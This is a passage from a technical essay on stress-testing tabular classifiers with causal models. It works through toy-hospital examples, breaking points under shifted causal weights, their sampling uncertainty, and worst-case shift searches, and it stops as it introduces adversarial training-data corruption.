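Both models also passed the column checks. The OSMI model would have failed the stricter RMSEA limit of 0.06 that is common in psychometrics. Lafrance and colleagues justify their looser limit by saying that they want a representative generator, not a theory of mental health. The OSMI model has another weakness, which is that all its variables except age are categories converted to numbers. When a variable's answers have no natural order, such as "yes", "no" and "don't know", its covariances depend partly on how the analyst numbered the answers.

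The checks complement one another. RMSEA is based on covariances, which measure only straight-line relationships, so it could miss the blood-pressure problem above. A tree-based classifier that had learned that both extremes are dangerous would probably do worse on the generated rows than on the real ones, and the third check would detect the difference.

### Two models with the same fit

All three checks use data from the unchanged process, so a model can pass them and still respond wrongly to a shift. An example with two variables is enough to show this.

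In the toy hospital, disease affects whether doctors order a test. A rival model of these two variables alone reverses the arrow, so that doctors order the test for a random half of patients, and 73% of those tested become sick, compared with 27% of the others. Per 1,000 patients, both models generate 366 who are sick and tested, 134 who are sick and untested, 134 who are healthy and tested, and 366 who are healthy and untested. Their covariances, column distributions and classifier scores are therefore identical, and no check on unshifted data can tell the models apart.

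Now the cheaper test arrives, and the share of patients tested rises from 50% to 69%. In the true model, the analyst sets δ to 1, as in the earlier scenario. In the rival model, test orders have no cause, so the analyst simply raises their frequency. The crude classifier gets these results:

| After the shift | Disease → order | Order → disease |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who are sick | 50% | 59% |
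| Recall | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Specificity | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Precision | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Accuracy | 0.69 | 0.73 |

If the hospital requires a precision of at least 0.7, the classifier fails under the first graph and passes under the second. We can reject the second graph because ordering a test doesn't make anyone ill. For many pairs of survey variables, the causal direction is less clear. People who expect trouble for discussing their mental health may avoid the subject with coworkers, or they may expect trouble because nobody at work discusses it. It is safest to run the scenario on every graph that neither the data nor the experts rule out. Lafrance and colleagues did part of this by repeating their drift experiment on three alternative graphs.

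Even with the right causal arrows, a model can fit the data almost perfectly and get a mechanism wrong. *Beyond Distributional Fidelity* (Tao, He and colleagues, 2026) proves this for treatments that few people receive. Suppose 1% of patients take a drug that does nothing, and a generator gives them a large benefit. For any event, the real and generated probabilities differ by at most one percentage point, because 99% of patients are unaffected. But the error in the drug's effect is as large as the invented benefit. A scenario in which half of all patients take the drug would put this error in half the rows.

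The third check is weak at catching errors of this kind. *Generative Synthetic Data for Causal Inference* (Xu, 2026) shows that when a model learns to predict outcomes, an error in a treatment's effect is weighted by π(1 − π), where π is the probability of treatment. This weight is 0.25 when half of patients receive the treatment and about 0.01 when 1% do. In one of Xu's simulations, classifiers trained on rows from an LLM-based generator predicted real outcomes well, but two standard methods estimated the treatment effect in those rows at 0.475 and 0.510, when the true value was 0.418.

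### Generators without a causal graph

Deep generative models can produce realistic rows without a causal graph. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) uses one to create shifted test data. Its method, 3S Testing, trains a generator on the real test set. The paper uses CTGAN, in which one neural network produces rows while another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The tester then picks one or more columns and gives them a new distribution, for example by raising everyone's age by five years. The method draws values for these columns, and the generator fills in the others to match.

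The tester can also use partial knowledge of the deployment site, such as the patients' average age or a list of their ages and genders. Because generators make mistakes, van Breugel and colleagues suggest training several and measuring uncertainty by the spread of their results. They report that the method's estimates were closer to performance on real shifted data than those of several alternatives.

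3S Testing assumes that the other columns keep the same relationship to the chosen ones. This is reasonable for a column without causes, such as age, provided no hidden factor affects both it and the others. The assumption fails for test orders. If the tester raises the share of tested patients to 69%, the generator makes 73% of them sick, as in the original data, and the results match the right-hand column of the table above. Those results would be correct if, for example, a hospital started admitting more patients whom other doctors had already tested, but they are wrong for a new testing policy. Van Breugel and colleagues state that concept shift is outside the method's scope.

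### How well generators preserve causal structure

 Jiang and colleagues tested 13 generators on datasets that include six with expert-validated causal graphs. For each of these six, they derived the independences that the true graph implies and tested whether they hold in the generated rows. They also measured how well classifiers or regressions trained on the generated rows predict the dataset's target in real ones. The table gives scores for the real data and seven of the generators, normalised so that 1 marks the best result on a dataset and 0 the worst:

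| Source of rows | Type | Independences | Prediction of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | – | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| TabSyn | Diffusion model | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| TabDDPM | Diffusion model | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| TVAE | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Bayesian network | Graph learned from the data | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| SMOTE | Interpolation between similar rows | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| GReaT | Language model | 0.16 | 0.27 |
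| CTGAN | Adversarial network | 0.08 | 0.80 |

CTGAN, the generator in 3S Testing, is among the better generators at preserving the information a model needs to predict the target, but it scores lowest on independences. Diffusion models, which learn to reconstruct rows from noise, score highest on independences. Jiang and colleagues think this is because diffusion models reconstruct all columns together and impose no order on them. The Bayesian network's low score suggests that using a graph straight from a discovery algorithm is risky.

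A perfect score for independences would not establish the directions of the arrows, because every graph in a Markov equivalence class implies the same independences. An earlier paper on the benchmark, *How Well Does Your Tabular Generator Learn the Structure of Tabular Data?* (2025), explains that scoring directions would require a separate discovery method. For real datasets without a known graph, Jiang and colleagues propose predicting each column from all the others and averaging the results. The average had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the independence score, compared with 0.14 for predicting the target alone. This average would make a useful fourth acceptance check.

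Tao and colleagues measured treatment effects in synthetic data. One of their datasets, IHDP, combines real records from an early-childhood programme with simulated outcomes. TabDDPM matched the real distribution more closely than TabSyn on all five of their measures, yet its error in the average treatment effect was three times as large (0.131 against 0.043). CTGAN's error was 3.93. Adding a penalty for wrong effects to TabDDPM's training reduced its error by 30%.

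Another remedy is to model the mechanisms separately, as an SCM does. Xu used a generator only for the patients' background variables and fitted separate models for treatment and outcome. In the main simulation, this cut the mean squared error of one standard effect estimate from 0.185 to 0.011 for an adversarial network and from 0.0047 to 0.0004 for an LLM. But where the treatment effect was simple, the LLM sometimes did better when it generated all the variables.

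Tugnoli and colleagues used TabPFN to generate each variable from its direct causes in a causal graph. With the true graph, this method reproduced the correlations between variables significantly more accurately than TabPFN alone in 24 of 35 combinations of dataset and training size, and less accurately in 2. With a graph that the PC algorithm inferred from the training rows, it was more accurate in none and less accurate in 7. A flexible generator can therefore replace the linear equations, but it still needs a good graph. It also has no single weight that an analyst could reduce by a third to represent a weaker relationship, and Lafrance and colleagues leave defining such shifts in non-linear models to future work.

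## Shifting one causal mechanism and measuring the damage

Lafrance and colleagues stress-test a classifier by changing a weight in the causal model, a method they call causal parametric drift simulation. The analyst keeps the classifier fixed, shifts the weight in small steps, and records how the classifier's performance changes.

### The algorithm

Suppose β is the fitted weight of a cause in the equation for its effect. The analyst replaces it with

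β′ = (1 + δ) × β

The shift size δ is now a proportion. At δ = −0.35 the relationship is 35% weaker, at −1 it has disappeared, and at 0.5 it is half as strong again. (In the cheaper-test scenario, δ was an amount added to the intercept.) The procedure has six steps:

1. Fit the causal model and train the classifier, both on real rows.
2. Generate rows from the unmodified model and score the classifier on them. This is the result for δ = 0.
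3. Move δ by a small step and replace β with (1 + δ)β.
4. Generate new rows in causal order, keeping every other weight and all the noise distributions as they were.
5. Have the classifier label the new rows, and compare its labels with the generated classes.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until δ reaches the end of its range.

The scores plotted against δ form the robustness curve. The breaking point is the δ closest to 0 at which the score is below the threshold.

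In the toy hospital we can calculate the curve exactly. Suppose disease comes to have less influence on whether doctors order the test. The policy is σ(−1 + 2Y), so the weight to shift is 2, and the probability of an order for a sick patient becomes σ(1 + 2δ). For a healthy patient it stays at 0.27. The crude classifier, which goes by test orders alone, gets these results:

| δ | Recall | Precision |
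|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| −0.2 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| −0.4 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| −0.6 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| −0.8 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

With a minimum precision of 0.7, the breaking point is about −0.24.

Multiplying a weight can't create a relationship that the fitted model lacks, because a weight of 0 stays 0 for every δ. To simulate a new dependence, the analyst has to add an arrow and choose its weight by hand.

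Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *CaDrift*, also shift mechanisms in a structural causal model, but they do so to test classifiers that keep learning as new rows arrive. Their program creates the equations instead of fitting them to a source dataset. It then replaces the function behind a variable, swaps two classes, or shifts the distribution of a variable that has no causes in the model. The change can happen all at once, through a period in which old and new rows mix, or by a small amount with every row. The classifiers' accuracy tends to drop after a shift and then gradually recover. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) describes a similar generator and classifies drift by the part of the causal model that changes.

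The speed of the change matters for classifiers that keep learning. A fixed classifier has the same expected score at δ = −0.3 whether the relationship weakened overnight or over ten years.

### The Self Help experiment

Lafrance and colleagues tried their method on two OSMI classifiers, an XGBoost model and a random forest, both with default settings. In their Self Help scenario, employees still report that their mental health interferes with their work, but more of them consider professional treatment inaccessible or useless and try to treat themselves. In the causal model, this weakens the arrow from work interference to treatment, the outcome the classifiers predict. They predicted more false positives because they expected the classifiers to rely heavily on work interference. Their threshold was a precision of 0.7.

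They moved δ from 0 to −0.5 in 20 steps. For the robustness curve, they generated 3,000 rows from the unmodified model, then 200 at each step, then another 3,000 at δ = −0.5, and averaged each measure over a moving window of 300 rows. XGBoost's precision fell by about 0.15. They put the breaking point at about −0.35, where precision fell below 0.7 and stayed there. The random forest's curve had the same shape and a similar breaking point.

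They also scored XGBoost on 500 generated rows at each value of δ. The table shows every second value:

| δ | Precision | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.739 |
| −0.05 | 0.777 | 0.830 | 0.728 |
| −0.10 | 0.801 | 0.838 | 0.764 |
| −0.15 | 0.683 | 0.836 | 0.648 |
| −0.20 | 0.739 | 0.822 | 0.729 |
| −0.25 | 0.707 | 0.839 | 0.714 |
| −0.30 | 0.644 | 0.789 | 0.695 |
| −0.35 | 0.717 | 0.789 | 0.688 |
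| −0.40 | 0.662 | 0.783 | 0.654 |
| −0.45 | 0.657 | 0.761 | 0.645 |
| −0.50 | 0.688 | 0.733 | 0.672 |

Recall falls from 0.833 to 0.733, although Lafrance and colleagues describe it as stable. The drop is too large to attribute to chance. Between the first five and the last five of the 21 samples, average recall falls from 0.835 to 0.757, and average precision falls from 0.780 to 0.672. So the classifier misses more of the people who did seek treatment, as well as producing more false positives, as the scenario predicted. A tester who had required a recall of 0.8 would have found a failure at about the same δ.

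### How uncertain the breaking point is

In the 500-row samples, precision first drops below 0.7 at δ = −0.15, long before the stated breaking point, but at −0.35 it is above the threshold, at 0.717. Sampling error can account for both results.

*Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard error of precision as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the precision and n is the number of rows that the classifier labels positive. We can infer from the reported accuracy, recall and specificity that XGBoost labelled roughly 270 of every 500 rows positive. Near the threshold, the standard error is therefore √(0.7 × 0.3 / 270), or about 0.03. In the full set of samples, the precision at δ = −0.15 is 0.06, or about two standard errors, below the average of its two neighbours. We should expect about one deviation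 of that size in 21 samples.

The share of positive cases also varies by chance, and precision varies with it. The sample at δ = −0.30, which has the lowest precision, contains only about 42% treatment-seekers, compared with 51% on average in the first five samples.

Errors of this size matter because the curve is so shallow. A straight line fitted to all 21 values of precision falls by only 0.026 for every 0.1 of δ, so an error of 0.03 in precision can move the breaking point by more than 0.1. The estimate also depends on the rule for reading it off:

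| Data and rule | Breaking point |
|---|---|
| 500-row samples, first value below 0.7 | −0.15 |
| 500-row samples, first of three consecutive values below 0.7 | −0.275 |
| 500-row samples, fitted straight line | −0.30 |
| 500-row samples, first value after which all stay below 0.7 | −0.375 |
| Moving-window curve | about −0.35 |
| 50 repetitions, three consecutive values below 0.7 | mean −0.327, 95% interval −0.444 to −0.206 |
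| Three alternative causal graphs | about −0.30 to −0.40 |

Lafrance and colleagues themselves treat the breaking point as an order-of-magnitude estimate, which seems right.

The 50 repetitions changed only the random numbers used to generate rows, while the graph, the weights and the classifier stayed the same. The paper calls this a bootstrap, but a bootstrap normally resamples the original data, which here would mean drawing new sets of survey respondents and refitting the equations each time. The interval therefore measures how much runs of this size differ from one another, and it would shrink if each run generated more rows. It leaves out the uncertainty from fitting the model to a limited survey.

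Whittle and colleagues suggest a 95% confidence interval no wider than 0.1 for studies of real patients, which would take about 565 rows here. With 15,000 rows per step, the standard error of precision would be about 0.005 and the resulting error in the breaking point about 0.02. Reusing the same noise terms at every step also helps, because each point on the curve then describes the same simulated people under a different δ.

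Lafrance and colleagues also repeated the experiment on three other causal graphs. For the first, they relaxed the PC algorithm's significance level from 5% to 10% and kept only the constraints on age and gender. For the second, they used a 20% level and no constraints, and for the third, a 20% level and a deliberately implausible arrow from treatment to the employer's benefits. The breaking points were about −0.35, −0.30 and −0.40. They conclude that the vulnerability depends on the classifier and not on the details of the generator.

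I would put it more cautiously: the breaking point survived some changes to the graph.

Results vary no more between graphs than between repeated runs on one graph, so the experiment could not detect a small effect of the choice of graph. All the graphs must also contain the arrow from work interference to treatment, because that is the arrow the experiment weakens. None of them covers the possibility that treatment reduces interference.

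### The effect of a shift depends on where zero is

The same δ can produce different data depending on how the analyst codes the cause as a number. Suppose a survey records work interference as a whole number x from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), with each answer equally common. The probability that a respondent seeks treatment is σ(−2 + x), so the intercept is −2 and the weight is 1. A second analyst centres the variable by subtracting its average, 2, which gives an intercept of 0 and the same weight. The two models are identical, because every respondent has the same probability of seeking treatment in both. Then each analyst halves the weight:

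| Probability of seeking treatment | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Weight halved, codes 0 to 4 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Weight halved, centred codes | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

With codes from 0 to 4, the share of people who seek treatment (the base rate) falls from 0.50 to 0.29. With centred codes it stays at 0.50, because the decrease among people with severe interference offsets the increase among people with none. Changing the weight tilts the line around the point where the cause equals zero, and the coding sets that point.

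Wurm and Reitan (2025), in *Mean centering is not necessary in regression analyses*, show that centring changes what some coefficients mean but not the underlying results. This holds for an unaltered fitted model, but if an analyst multiplies one coefficient and leaves the intercept alone, the generated data depend on where the variable's zero lies. Halving the effect of weight gives the same data in kilograms and pounds, which share a zero, but halving the effect of temperature gives different data in Celsius and Fahrenheit, which don't.

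The choice of codes also changes the breaking point. A classifier that predicts treatment whenever x is 3 or 4 has a precision of 0.81 before the shift. Its precision falls below 0.7 at a δ of −0.18 with codes from 0 to 4, but at −0.42 with centred codes. This gap is as wide as the 95% interval from the 50 repetitions.

The OSMI survey records answers about work interference as "often", "sometimes", "rarely", "never" and "no answer", but Lafrance and colleagues don't state which number they gave to each. Their reported measures imply that the share of people who had sought treatment fell only slightly, from about 51% in the first five samples to 48% in the last five. Only the treatment equation had changed, so any large drop among some respondents must have been nearly cancelled by a rise among others. The Self Help story doesn't explain such a rise. If people who struggle at work turn away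 from professional help and everyone else behaves as before, fewer people should seek treatment overall.

Neither coding is correct for every scenario. If zero means no interference, the uncentred version fits Self Help well. If a different scenario has the same number of people seeking treatment, but for reasons less connected with work, the analyst would want to hold the base rate fixed. Austin (2023), in *The iterative bisection procedure*, explains how to find the intercept that does this. The analyst starts with two intercepts, one giving too low a rate and the other too high, then tries the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the target, and repeats. In Austin's example, with ten covariates and a target of 10%, 14 rounds produced an intercept of −4.369 and a rate of 9.99%.

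When an effect has three or more categories, each category has its own weight for a given cause, and only the differences between these weights affect the outcome. For example, weights of 0 and 1 for two categories are equivalent to −0.5 and 0.5 if the analyst also lowers all the others by 0.5. But halving only the second weight leaves a difference of 0.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. Multiplying all the categories' weights for that cause by 1 + δ gives the same result in both cases.

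Anyone who publishes a breaking point should therefore state the numeric code for each answer, whether the intercept changed along with the weight, and the base rate at every δ. A table like the one above would also let experts check whether the simulated people behave as they should under the scenario.

### Over-reliance or a harder task

Lafrance and colleagues interpret their result as evidence that XGBoost relies too much on work interference. A falling curve alone doesn't establish this, because weakening a cause usually makes the outcome harder for any classifier to predict.

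The example with five answers shows the two effects separately. Before the shift, the classifier that predicts treatment when x is 3 or 4 has an accuracy of 0.74, the best that any rule based on x can achieve. After the centred shift, its accuracy is 0.64, which is still the best possible, so retraining would not improve it. After the uncentred shift, its accuracy is 0.66, while a rule that predicts no treatment for anyone would reach 0.71, so the classifier's outdated rule lowers its accuracy by 0.05.

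A tester can estimate this damage by training a second classifier on rows generated at the same δ and comparing the two on fresh rows. If the second does much better, retraining or a different choice of features could help. If both do badly, the features no longer contain enough information, and the organisation needs new features or should stop using the classifier. Lafrance and colleagues recommend watching for changes in what the work-interference question means to respondents and reconsidering whether to use it as a feature. Without the second classifier, a tester can't easily tell whether dropping the question would help.

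### Choosing the threshold

The breaking point is very sensitive to the minimum precision. On the fitted line for XGBoost, a minimum of 0.75 gives a breaking point of −0.11, 0.70 gives −0.30, and 0.65 gives −0.50. Lafrance and colleagues say that small changes in this threshold don't affect their qualitative conclusions, which is true of the downward trend.

Their reason for using precision is that the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ignores true negatives. Precision ignores them too. The guidance they cite, by Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, calls precision a partial measure and recommends judging usefulness by net benefit:

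Net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, N is the number of rows, and t is the predicted probability above which acting is worthwhile. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate net benefit with a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common threshold for advanced surgery is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Each false positive therefore counts one-ninth as much as a true positive. Among 894 women, the model produced 414 true positives and 164 false positives, for a net benefit of 0.44.

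By the same formula, net benefit is above 0, the score for labelling nobody positive, exactly when precision is above t. A minimum precision of 0.7 is therefore appropriate if a false positive does 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as much harm as a true positive does good. An employer in that position should also label people positive only when their predicted probability is above 0.7, instead of XGBoost's default of 0.5.

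If the two are equally important, t is 0.5 and XGBoost's net benefit falls from about 0.32 at δ = 0 to about 0.19 at δ = −0.5. The classifier is still clearly better than labelling nobody or everybody positive, which both score close to 0. By this standard, it never reaches a breaking point in the range tested.

A threshold can also rule out chance. Nguyen and colleagues count a fall in accuracy as harmful only if it exceeds what sampling noise could produce, which is about 4.8 percentage points with 1,280 rows. This limit shrinks with the square root of the number of rows, so with a million generated rows it would be below 0.2 points. It is a sensible minimum for small real datasets. With unlimited generated rows, almost any shift would cause a fall larger than the limit, and a tester could judge which falls matter only by the consequences of the errors.

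Fixing the threshold and solving for the shift spares the analyst from guessing the size of the shift in advance, as measures of performance under a bad shift require. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (2022) points out that this size is difficult to guess, whereas an acceptable level of performance is easier to specify. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) similarly perturbs the data until a model's loss reaches a preset level. But somebody still has to judge whether a shift large enough to reach the threshold could happen. Lafrance and colleagues call the Self Help shift plausible without estimating how far the relationship might weaken. Fitting the same equation to surveys from several years would show how much its weight normally varies.

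### Shifting several mechanisms together

A scenario can assign a separate δ to each of several weights. This can reveal failures that occur only when two changes happen together, which testing one mechanism at a time would miss.

In the toy hospital, a fall in prevalence to 10% left the crude classifier's accuracy at 0.73, and the cheaper test alone lowered it to 0.69. Both changes together would lower it to 0.54, well below the 0.69 or so that a tester might expect from the separate results. Once nine in ten patients are healthy, accuracy depends almost entirely on specificity, which the cheaper test lowers.

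*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) criticises one-at-a-time testing in mathematical modelling because it never reaches combinations where several factors are extreme together. If all the possible combinations of settings form a cube with the usual settings at its centre, these combinations are in the corners. With ten factors, moving one at a time leaves more than 99.75% of the cube unexplored.

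But many of those unexplored combinations may be impossible in practice. *Eight quick tips for data-model integration in ecology* notes that varying all the inputs together can produce unrealistic systems. As a compromise, the analyst can combine only changes that share a cause. If the cheaper test is also less accurate, the analyst can link the two shifts, so that every increase in testing comes with a fixed loss of accuracy. The scenario still has a single δ, a robustness curve and a breaking point.

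When several mechanisms shift independently, the breaking point becomes a boundary between combinations of shifts that the classifier can withstand and those it can't. Mapping this boundary with 21 settings per mechanism requires testing 441 combinations for two mechanisms and more than 16 trillion for ten. Thams and colleagues warn that even with a complete map, results can be too optimistic if the chosen shifts leave out important real-world changes.

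## Searching for the most damaging plausible scenario

Even when there are too many combinations of shifts to test, a tester can search for the most damaging one. The tester decides which mechanisms may change and by how much, and an algorithm searches for the worst case within those limits. If the algorithm finds the worst case and the classifier still performs well there, it will perform at least as well under every other shift the limits allow. If the classifier performs badly, the tester knows which shift to worry about.

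### Parametric robustness sets

In 2022, Thams and colleagues proposed a search of this kind for causal mechanisms. Let W be a binary variable whose mechanism may shift, such as the test order, and let Z stand for its direct causes. Its mechanism has the form

P(W = 1 | Z) = σ(η(Z))

where η(Z), the log-odds, can be any function of the causes. The analyst adds a shift function s, which equals 0 when δ is 0:

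P_δ(W = 1 | Z) = σ(η(Z) + s(Z; δ))

In the toy hospital, η is −1 + 2Y, and each choice of s describes a different change in the testing policy:

| Shift function | What changes |
|---|---|
| s = δ | Doctors order more or fewer tests for everybody, as in the cheaper-test scenario. |
| s = 2δY | Disease has more or less influence on the decision, as in the robustness curve for the toy hospital. |
| s = δ₀(1 − Y) + δ₁Y | Testing changes by one amount for healthy patients and by another for sick ones. |

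As the last row shows, δ can contain several numbers, and it can also cover several mechanisms at once. A limit on δ defines a parametric robustness set, the collection of distributions the tester considers plausible. The same scheme works for numeric variables if their distributions belong to the exponential family, which includes the normal and gamma distributions.

### Reweighting existing rows

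A tester can estimate performance under such a shift without generating any data, by giving the existing rows unequal weight. The weight of a row is its probability after the shift divided by its probability before. All the mechanisms that stay the same cancel out of this ratio, which leaves

w = P_δ(W | Z) / P(W | Z)

Since σ(z) = e^z / (1 + e^z), the ratio is e^s(1 + e^η) / (1 + e^(η+s)) when W is 1. When W is 0, it is the same expression without the factor e^s. One formula covers both cases:

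w = e^(sW) × (1 + e^η) / (1 + e^(η+s))

The error rate after the shift is the average of w × ℓ over the original rows, where the loss ℓ is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct label. For the cheaper test with δ = 1 and the crude classifier, the calculation runs as follows:

| Patients | Original rows | Weight | Weighted rows | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, tested | 366 | 1.20 | 440 | Right |
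| Sick, untested | 134 | 0.44 | 60 | Wrong |
| Healthy, untested | 366 | 0.68 | 250 | Right |
| Healthy, tested | 134 | 1.86 | 250 | Wrong |

The classifier is right for 690 of 1,000 weighted rows. This accuracy of 0.69 matches the one calculated directly under the shifted policy. The healthy patients tested under the old policy represent those whom doctors would test under the new one.

Reweighting needs an equation only for the mechanism that shifts. A mistake in the equation for the test result would distort generated rows, but it doesn't affect reweighting because the results come from real patients.

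The drawback of reweighting is that a few rows can end up with most of the weight. Suppose doctors at another hospital order the test for 1% of healthy patients, and we want to estimate the classifier's error rate if they ordered it for 50%. Each tested healthy patient then has a weight of 50, and each untested one a weight of about 0.5. Out of 1,000 healthy patients, the ten who were tested carry half of the total weight, and one error among them raises the estimated error rate for healthy patients by five percentage points. The effective sample size, commonly calculated as (Σw)² / Σw², is about 40 equally weighted rows.

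### A quadratic approximation

To avoid large weights, Thams and colleagues approximate the expected loss near the original distribution with a second-order Taylor expansion:

E_δ[ℓ] ≈ E[ℓ] + δᵀg + ½ δᵀHδ

The gradient g says how fast the loss changes as δ moves away from 0, and the Hessian H describes how the loss curves. When s = δ, the weight of a row changes at a rate of W − E[W | Z] at the start. Multiplying this by the loss and averaging gives the gradient as a conditional covariance, and the Hessian has a similar form:

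g = E[cov(ℓ, W | Z)]

H = E[cov(ℓ, (W − E[W | Z])² | Z)]

The gradient is therefore large if errors and test orders tend to occur together among patients with the same causes. To estimate it, the analyst fits one model that predicts the loss from Z and another that predicts W from Z, then averages the product of their residuals. The analyst can do this without access to the classifier, as long as its errors were recorded.

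In the toy hospital, the crude classifier errs on healthy patients exactly when a doctor orders the test, so the covariance among them is 0.27 × 0.73, or about 0.197. It errs on sick patients exactly when no doctor orders the test, so their covariance is −0.197. Each group makes up half of the patients, so the gradient for separate shifts in the two groups is (0.098, −0.098). The error rate therefore rises fastest if doctors test more healthy patients and fewer sick ones.

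If testing has to change equally for everybody, the two effects cancel and the gradient is 0, so the estimated drop in accuracy comes entirely from the second-order term, 0.045δ². This estimate is accurate for small shifts but not for large ones. At δ = 1 the approximation gives an accuracy of 0.686, while the true value is 0.690. At δ = 3 it gives 0.32, while the true value is 0.55.

The analyst limits the length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared components, to λ. Specialised algorithms can efficiently find the highest point of a quadratic surface within this limit, even when the surface curves upward in some directions. Maximising the reweighted loss directly has no such guarantee. In the toy hospital with λ = 1, the worst shift raises the log-odds of a test by 0.71 for healthy patients and lowers them by 0.71 for sick ones. Doctors then test 43% of the healthy and 57% of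 the sick, and accuracy falls to 0.57.

Whether the approximation beats reweighting depends on the variable. In a simulation of laboratory testing, reweighting stayed accurate for large changes in test orders, which are binary, while the approximation became inaccurate. For a shift in average age, the variance of the reweighted estimate grew rapidly. Another example by Thams and colleagues shifts the mean of a normal variable. The two methods have similar variances at a shift of one standard deviation, but at three, the variance of reweighting is roughly a thousand times as large.

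### The test on CelebA

Thams and colleagues tried their search on a classifier that predicts gender from photographs of faces. Each photograph has tabular attributes, such as whether the person is bald or wears lipstick, and the shifts act on these attributes. The researchers wrote an SCM for the attributes and generated matching faces with a model trained on the CelebA dataset, so they could measure the classifier's true accuracy under any shift. Eight attributes could shift, with a separate parameter for every combination of their causes, for a total of 31.

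With λ = 2, the quadratic search lowered accuracy from 0.912 to 0.874 on average over 100 simulations. A search that minimised the reweighted accuracy found a less damaging shift, with an accuracy of 0.889, and took 2.14 seconds, compared with 0.01 for the quadratic search. In a typical result of the quadratic search, the share of older women who were bald rose from 4.7% to 10.9%, and the share of young men who were bald fell from 37.8% to 21.4%. The classifier seems to use baldness as a cue for gender. None of 400 random shifts of the same size lowered accuracy as much.

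The table shows what happened when they raised the limit:

| λ | Quadratic search: true accuracy | Quadratic estimate | Reweighted estimate of the same shift | Reweighted search: true accuracy | Reweighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.874 | 0.863 | 0.863 | 0.889 | 0.821 |
| 4 | 0.812 | 0.798 | 0.795 | 0.830 | 0.670 |
| 6 | 0.736 | 0.711 | 0.715 | 0.746 | 0.463 |
| 8 | 0.681 | 0.601 | 0.658 | 0.670 | 0.264 |
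| 10 | 0.648 | 0.466 | 0.625 | 0.596 | 0.130 |

The last two columns show a danger of searching with a noisy estimate. Among many candidate shifts, the search tends to select those whose estimated accuracy is too low by chance, much as searching through many subgroups produces false alarms. At λ = 10, the estimated accuracy was 0.130 for shifts under which the classifier's actual accuracy was 0.596. Reweighting was far more reliable when used only to evaluate a shift that the quadratic search had already chosen, with an average error of about two percentage points or less.

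Apart from small simulations like the hospital, Thams and colleagues didn't try the method on purely tabular data. The experiment is good evidence that the search works, but a medical or credit classifier could lose much more or much less accuracy.

### Worst-case subpopulations

An earlier method requires no formula for the shift. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, look for the part of the existing data on which a model does worst. The tester names the variables whose distribution must stay fixed, such as age and disease, and those that may shift, such as test orders. The tester also chooses q, the fraction of rows to keep. The worst-case loss is then

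R(q) = max over h of (1/q) × E[h(W, Z) × μ(W, Z)], subject to E[h(W, Z) | Z] = q

W stands for the variables that may shift and Z for the fixed ones, which can include more than the direct causes of W. The function μ is the expected loss for each combination of W and Z, and h, between 0 and 1, is the share of rows with that combination that stay in the sample. The condition on the right keeps the same fraction of patients for each combination of age and disease status, so the sample can't become older or sicker. Within each of these groups, the method keeps the patients with the highest expected loss.

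When Subbaswamy and colleagues let all the features of a real diagnostic model shift together, the worst sample had a very different mix of ages from the original, but the mix stayed the same when only test orders could shift.

They also tested the method on a real change of hospital. Their model diagnosed sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in emergency patients at one hospital. That hospital ordered a certain laboratory test for 11% of these patients, while a second hospital with similar patients ordered it for 23%. The worst-case sample from the first hospital's data reached an ordering rate of 23% when it contained 39% of the patients. The model's estimated accuracy on this sample roughly matched its actual accuracy at the second hospital.

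This close match is encouraging, but it comes from only one pair of hospitals, and the researchers needed the second hospital's ordering rate to know which sample size to look at. The match may also be partly luck, since a worst case should usually be worse than what really happens. The correlation between sepsis and test orders was weaker in smaller samples, so the model would probably do worse at a hospital that tests widely instead of selectively. However, doubling the ordering rate caused only a small loss of accuracy.

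The method's weakness is that q is hard to interpret. In the toy hospital with q = 0.5, the method keeps 250 of the 500 sick patients, starting with the 134 whom the crude classifier gets wrong, and does the same for the healthy. Accuracy falls to 0.46. At any q below 0.27, errors fill the whole sample, so it contains only healthy patients who have had the test and sick patients who haven't, and accuracy is 0.

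Thams and colleagues found the same extreme with their own classifier, which also uses the test result. A tester who asks for the worst fifth of the data may not realise that this amounts to a hospital where doctors test all the healthy patients and none of the sick. Thams and colleagues nevertheless regard the two methods as complementary. A tester can use subpopulations without choosing a shift function, but can rule out absurd policies more easily with parametric shifts.

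Neither method can evaluate events that never occur in the data. As Subbaswamy and colleagues point out, records from an emergency department can't show how a model would perform in intensive care. A causal model can generate such cases, but the data can't confirm that its equations hold for them.

### Searching for errors in the training data

So far the classifier has stayed fixed while its input data have changed, but faulty records can also do damage when developers use them to fit the classifier. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents SAVAGE, a program that searches for the most harmful errors in training data. It corrupts the training rows, reruns the whole pipeline, including any data cleaning, and scores the resulting classifier on test rows that are normally left intact.

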